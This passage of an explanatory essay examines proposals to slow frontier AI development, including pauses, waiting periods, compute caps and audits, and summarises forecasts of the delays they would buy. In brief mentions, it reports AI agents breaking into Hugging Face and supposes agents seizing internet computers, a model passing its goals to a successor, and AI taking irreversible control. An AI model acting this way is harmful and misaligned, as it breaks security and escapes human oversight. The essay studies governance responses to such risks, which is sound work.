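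Irving also disputes that conditional pauses are strictly easier to obtain. To carry one out, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies tend not to do. Conditional promises can also produce a deadlock, for example if three companies each wait for the other two to stop.

Irving is probably right about carrying out a conditional pause, but Alexander's side has the stronger case on getting companies to agree to one. A company risks little by promising to stop when its rivals do, because it may never have to stop. Anthropic's promise to follow its own industry-wide recommendations has this weakness, because Anthropic decides whether it is confident enough about the other companies.

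A temporary unilateral pause could break the deadlock, but it risks the company's lead. During a two-month pause, rivals' capabilities would grow 1.6-fold if they double every three months. Rivals close behind could take the lead before the company learns whether they will stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, still favours pausing first, partly to show China that the offer is serious. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to it.

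Alexander's fallback plan also has a timing problem. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises it as safety-minded companies racing ahead, then pausing together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. The companies would have to keep their promise when the model was most valuable and their rivals were catching up, with almost no room for error in judging the danger. Alexander accepts that they might fail to agree. His best argument, which Mowshowitz also finds strong, is that a global pause probably won't happen, so people need a plan for that case.

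Even a joint pause requires a way to detect cheating. In Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause by the United States and China admits that China might agree and then secretly break the agreement. The proposal would stop both countries from training new models but let people keep using existing ones, so inspectors would have to distinguish computing used for training from computing used to run existing models.

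### Automatic action and discretion

People who favour automatic action distrust decisions made under pressure. When a worrying test result arrives, the company may have customers waiting and a rival about to launch. The people who know the model best have often spent months building it. A rule that already requires the company to hold the model back saves time and gives the safety team a commitment to cite. Rivals and governments can also see what the company will do and plan accordingly.

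People who favour discretion reply that a precise rule can still be wrong. Their best example is Anthropic's biology testing. The company's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. A rule based on the quick tests might have stopped training for no good reason, while one that required conclusive proof might never have taken effect. Automatic action could also force the most careful developer to stop just when defenders needed its model.

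Painter describes an escape clause that applies when dangerous models are already widely available and stopping would make things worse. A company may then continue, but it must warn the authorities that the risk is intolerably high, call for government intervention, and be open with its staff and the public. These duties make breaking the rule embarrassing but still possible. Painter wants companies to specify the duties in more detail, because otherwise they could use the exception while doing little to meet them.

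Leaving the decision to companies has worked fairly well for safeguards of modest cost. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted some before they had firm evidence that a model needed them. There is much less reason to trust companies' discretion over a long pause, because no company has yet chosen one. A developer could make a brief pause automatic, and managers could use the time to examine the evidence before deciding whether to extend it. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, a 30-day pause would reduce the developer's lead by about 0.2 doublings.

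### Ways to make a promise hold

The most reliable way to ensure that a company keeps its promise is to build the safeguard before anyone needs it. In the earlier calculation, pausing cost the company 50 and prevented harm that it valued at 20. If having the safeguard nearly ready shortened the pause and cut its cost to 15, the company would keep its promise even if there were no penalty for breaking it. This probably helps explain why Anthropic kept its biology promise. It doesn't help with protection against states, because nobody yet knows how to provide that.

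A default can help when a decision is difficult, because it determines what happens if nobody decides. Under a strong default, a model that exceeds the trigger stays restricted until a named manager publishes a reason to release it. Without one, the people who want to restrict the model have to win the argument before launch. The strength of a default also depends on how strict the rule for exceptions is, since a default has no effect if the company approves every exception.

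Outside evaluators can make exceptions harder to hide. The auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme could also warn everyone at once, so no company would have to trust a rival's account of its own tests. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that auditors can bear so much responsibility, and objects to plans that make companies halt development whenever auditors find their safety arguments unconvincing. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to approve. He compares waiting for a dangerous model to braking only at the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. His criticism applies more strongly to auditors who decide whether a model is safe than to those who only check whether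 a score passed a level the company had already published, which is a much easier job.

A legal duty is the only one of these devices that binds rivals who wouldn't volunteer. It can also leave a company worse off for breaking a promise than for keeping it. But a duty to follow a published framework, like California's, is weak if the company can relax the framework just before reaching a trigger. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that people should design enforcement now, because policymakers will otherwise adopt a flawed version later.

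Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that were simple enough that everyone would notice a violation, and hard to change except in an emergency. They suggested that new economic rules might take effect only after two years. AI capabilities that double every 4.7 months would double more than five times in that period, so a badly set threshold could do a lot of damage before anyone was allowed to correct it. A better version for AI would let a company tighten a rule at once but make it wait several months before relaxing one. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have dropped its pause clause in February 2026, but the clause would have applied for several more months.

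An expiry date can make a company more or less cautious, depending on what expires. Anthropic's six-week delay ends unless Amodei extends it, so the release goes ahead if nobody makes a decision. If the company's permission to use a model expired instead, it would have to stop using the model unless it completed a new review. Putting an expiry date on a restriction makes a company more willing to accept it, but the date should leave enough time to build and test the missing safeguard.

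## Slowing development to fit the lag

A developer that can't shorten its lag can try to lengthen the doubling time. The longest tolerable lag is D × log2(M), so at a fixed margin it grows in proportion to the doubling time, D. In the earlier example, with an 8.5-month lag and a danger level twice the trigger, the doubling time would have to be 8.5 months. If capability now doubles every 4.7 months, its growth rate would have to fall by 45%. If it doubles every three months, the required cut is 65%.

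Slowing development helps only if work on safeguards continues. A company that stops both for two months is no better prepared when it resumes.

### Compute growth and time horizons

Many proposals for slowing AI would limit computing power, or compute, which outsiders can measure more easily than ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in compute would affect time horizons. Their model has two equations:

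Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A is how efficiently algorithms use it. The second equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve. That speed rises with E, the compute used for experiments, and β accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

If compute grows steadily, algorithms soon improve at a steady rate too. Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this implies that F is a power law, so doubling A × C always multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, whatever its starting value. The time horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

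Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its compute. The line flattened a little for the largest models, and many of the time horizons were estimates from other benchmarks. The researchers don't consider the test decisive.

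Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI systems will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% success, the predicted delay is seven years.

The most questionable assumption is that experiments, not researchers, limit progress in algorithms, which rules out an explosion of progress driven by AI researchers alone. When the team added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduced time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That would lengthen a doubling time of 4.7 months to 8.5 months, just enough for the example above. But the team assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year, and AI labour could grow much faster. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance.

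Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR's estimate overstates AI's share of the acceleration. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share from 80% to less than half. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so halving research compute would slow progress by 27% if labour stayed the same. Compute limits are therefore useful, but enough extra AI labour could cancel out their effect.

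Halving research compute once and then letting it grow at the old rate delays progress, but the old doubling time eventually returns. To keep the doubling time longer, a company has to keep compute growing more slowly.

### From an open letter to a waiting period

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Institute for Progress, a think tank, identifies three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow it is a good response. The letter doesn't justify these claims in detail or propose a speed for development.

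Two months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

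Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He compares studying those weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show what can go wrong, so he believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian ones.

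In his November essay, Amodei made the speed limit more concrete by proposing that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own for each model that advances the frontier. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that Anthropic's separate six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. The company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

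A 14-day wait is long enough for METR to estimate a time horizon if nothing goes badly wrong, but far too short for a laboratory trial. It also restricts only research on future capabilities. A company could sell the model during the wait, so the rule gives no direct protection against misuse by customers.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a stricter version, in which staff could use a new model only for safety testing during the wait. The developer would send an auditor a short code that identifies the exact version of the model, and the wait would start from that date. It would last 10 days at first and might rise to 90, since some problems, such as those involving many agents or very long tasks, take longer to find. Training could continue during the wait, and the auditor could permit early use of a particular version in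 an emergency.

### Broader limits

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes four possible rules:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, enforced by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for improving capabilities.
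- A ban on using models for AI research until at least nine months after their training ends.
- A limit on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, such as 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

Companies would have to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used that compute to improve capabilities would be paying for research its rivals could copy.

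The group, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, is confident that aggressive limits would be good once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about how much to slow down today.

IFP prefers a conditional approach. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, it would have incentives to move staff and compute from that research to serving customers, building new applications, or working on safety and resilience. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do now. IFP therefore recommends preparations that would be useful even if the danger turns out to be small, including more money for government testing and technology for verifying how companies use their chips.

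Slowing development only after a company crosses a threshold would avoid holding back research that turns out to be harmless, but capabilities would keep growing while officials decided whether the company had crossed it.

### How much delay the rules would buy

The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how AI might speed up its own development. Put simply, researchers and AI systems in the model use compute to find better methods, and these methods produce stronger AI systems, which then do more of the research. The Project can limit one of these inputs and see how much later each milestone arrives in the model.

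Lifland used the model to estimate the effects of Amodei's proposals. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model separately, with superintelligence as the milestone, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027.

| Measure | Milestone | Forecast delay | Source |
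|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
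| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

A waiting period doesn't stop research, because the company can keep using its previous model. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, a model from 60 days ago is only about 0.4 doublings behind the newest one, but it would be two doublings behind if capability doubled every month, so the rule has more effect when progress is faster. The total delay can also exceed 60 days, because the company starts using each new model for research a little late, which delays the next model further.

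Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the 14-day trial would add 84 days in all, and still finds it hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI goes through six more generations before humans lose control, with a 14-day wait for each and no progress during the waits. The forecasts in the table are shorter largely because, in them, research continues during the waits.

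The six-week pretraining delay has little effect for the same reason. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during those weeks and use them in the delayed run. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

The 15% cap has a much larger effect partly because it sharply cuts the compute available for capabilities research. In Larsen and Dean's example of an unrestricted company, this research uses 64% of compute, so the cap reduces its share by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, the research regains its former amount of compute after about 12.5 months, so the cap slows progress most at first.

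None of the forecasts is precise. Lifland describes the waiting-period figures as medians of wide distributions. The figures also rest on the generous assumption that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A company could evade a rule limited to "significantly greater" capabilities by making many small improvements. Gould and Bostock used the same model, so their results don't provide independent support, and nobody has yet observed the fully automated research that the model simulates.

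Delaying the automation of AI research also doesn't necessarily delay a particular danger by the same amount. Hacking ability, for example, might reach its danger level well before AI research is automated, when the rules have had little effect. If the forecasts applied to a developer's own danger level, the 14-day wait would roughly cover the two weeks of testing in the 8.5-month example. The 60-to-90-day wait would roughly cover the four months of building safeguards, but only for a danger that arrives near the end of the simulated period.

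### Moving compute to safety research

A company that slows its progress can use the freed compute to shorten its lag. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking more compute for safety from customers with taking it from capabilities research.

The model covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At first, half the company's compute goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The speed of progress is

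φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where F is the current level of capability, φ(F) is how productive a model at that level is as a researcher, K is total compute, and x is the share used for capabilities research. Gan sets ε at one half, so halving x reduces the speed to about 71% of its former level. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later risk.

Each month that a model is in use adds some risk, and so does each step to a stronger model. A slowdown doesn't by itself make the steps safer, and it adds months in which an existing model could cause a catastrophe. It reduces total risk only if researchers learn enough in the extra time to outweigh the risk from those added months.

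In the main scenario, the company takes compute from customers and spends more of it on safety early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. If the original chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of normal service. Safety work is more worthwhile early because it protects against all the risk that follows, and because customers give up less while compute is scarcer and models are weaker. Slowing capabilities research as well lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point.

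That result is good news for anyone who doesn't want to slow down, but it depends on how the company uses its compute. Gan finds that capabilities research becomes the better source of compute once it uses more than about 64% of the total, because cutting a very large research effort loses relatively little time. One leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to things other than serving paying customers. On those figures, some of the compute should come from capabilities research.

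In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both a monthly limit on risk and a maximum delay of 12 months. Without safety research, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. At the assumed productivity of safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months even with all the company's compute. The halvings would therefore take at least 17.2 of the 30 months available, and the company also needs compute to develop the model.

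Gan's solution is for the company to put all its compute into safety research for several months, then follow its original development path. Because its compute quadruples every year, a company that starts a year late can follow the same path with one eighth of its compute instead of half. At the assumed productivity, the plan that loses the least customer value starts with 7.5 months of safety research, and customers lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the loss rises to 13%, and the chance of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%.

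Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the 75% comes from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project. Gan's probabilities therefore show only what follows from those assumptions. The more useful result is that a company gains a lot by doing the safety work first, if what researchers learn from today's models also applies to stronger ones.

### Compute, time or judged risk

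A compute limit slows progress immediately and gives auditors a number to check. But the AI Futures Project points out that a limit set at a fixed percentage gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak. Time is more valuable later, when progress is more dangerous and stronger models can help with safety research. A nine-month rule on research models would allow faster progress early and slower progress later. The public would also probably use new models before the company used them in its own research, which would give outsiders a chance to notice problems.

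elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge compute caps to be about as good as such rules or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine the two, using the cap for an immediate slowdown and the waiting period for its longer-term effects. They consider the choice close enough that people should support whichever has a clearly better chance of being adopted.

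A limit on judged risk would let a company move quickly when its safeguards were strong. It could also require something more precise than a slowdown, such as withdrawing a model caught trying to pass on its own goals to its successor. In August, the AI Futures Project called this its best guess at the ideal system but warned that it would need more preparation. Even an ambitious limit might be weak. The project's example of 1% a month, applied across three companies for the whole period, would correspond to a chance of about 40% that AI takes irreversible control.

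By December, the Project was arguing that it was too early to rely on such judgements. Lifland disagrees with Amodei's preference for blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. He still thinks the government should have the power to block models, because leaving companies to weigh the risks of their own work would be worse.

The disagreement is mostly about which measurement people can trust soonest. Assessors can't yet say with any confidence whether a company's risk is 0.5% or 5% a month, but an auditor can check when training ended. A regulator could begin with limits on time and compute, and relax them for companies that make a convincing safety case. All companies without one would have to go slowly, so there would be less reason to complain that assessors had singled one out.

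### Rivals abroad

If American companies slow down alone, Chinese companies may overtake them. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. That limits a purely American slowdown to about a year, roughly the delay that Larsen and Dean expect from their 15% cap.

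In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the lead in models matters less than the lead in compute. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. With equally capable models, the American company might do research about 1.9 times as fast. It could give up some of its lead to improve safety and security, then match China's research speed with only part of its compute. Racing can also slow a company down. Accidents, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. And a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model.

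The compute advantage is a good reason to think America could delay briefly without losing its lead. It's a weaker argument for a long delay, because the advantage depends on export controls, and China could pool its companies' chips. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. A domestic slowdown also has a limited effect on misuse while foreign developers keep releasing open-weight models a few months behind the frontier.

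### Delayed benefits

Slower progress would also delay new medicines and other benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) adds that a delay might not be temporary. Investment has driven much of AI's recent progress, and if a pause frightened investors away, the money might not return for a long time.

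That is a serious objection to stopping completely, but a weaker one to rules that let companies keep selling their models. In Larsen and Dean's example, a slower company devotes 51% of its compute to customers, up from 19%, so people would get more use out of existing AI while they waited for better AI. They would still lose whatever only a better model could have done for them.

### Checking compliance

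Leicht complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice. Even a simple rule, such as a waiting period, can be hard to enforce. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that the company must also account for its compute, because staff could otherwise run the new model on unmonitored chips.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, classify it, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An auditor would check the records. Classification is the hard part because many experiments improve both safety and capabilities. They would count any job that advances capabilities as capabilities research. They admit that a company determined to cheat could get around their basic method, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If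 that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%, or 1.4 times its allowance. Development would still slow despite an error of that size, but the error might defeat a rule that left only 5% for capabilities research.

### Whom the rules would favour

Critics have long accused Anthropic of wanting regulation that would protect it from competitors. Large companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones, and under a percentage cap, the company with the most chips would still have the largest research programme. A slowdown could therefore preserve the current ranking of companies.

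Rules that apply only to the most capable models would spare small companies most of the burden. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would burden the leading companies most and help others catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws, and that following the rules shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. A company mainly seeking protection would probably have asked for the opposite.

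The AI Futures Project warns that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, while a compute limit would apply equally to every frontier company. Häggström criticises Amodei for recommending a wait of 60 to 90 days that he is unwilling to adopt unless competitors do too. An incumbent protecting its position would behave that way, but so would a company that sincerely wanted to slow down and feared losing its lead.
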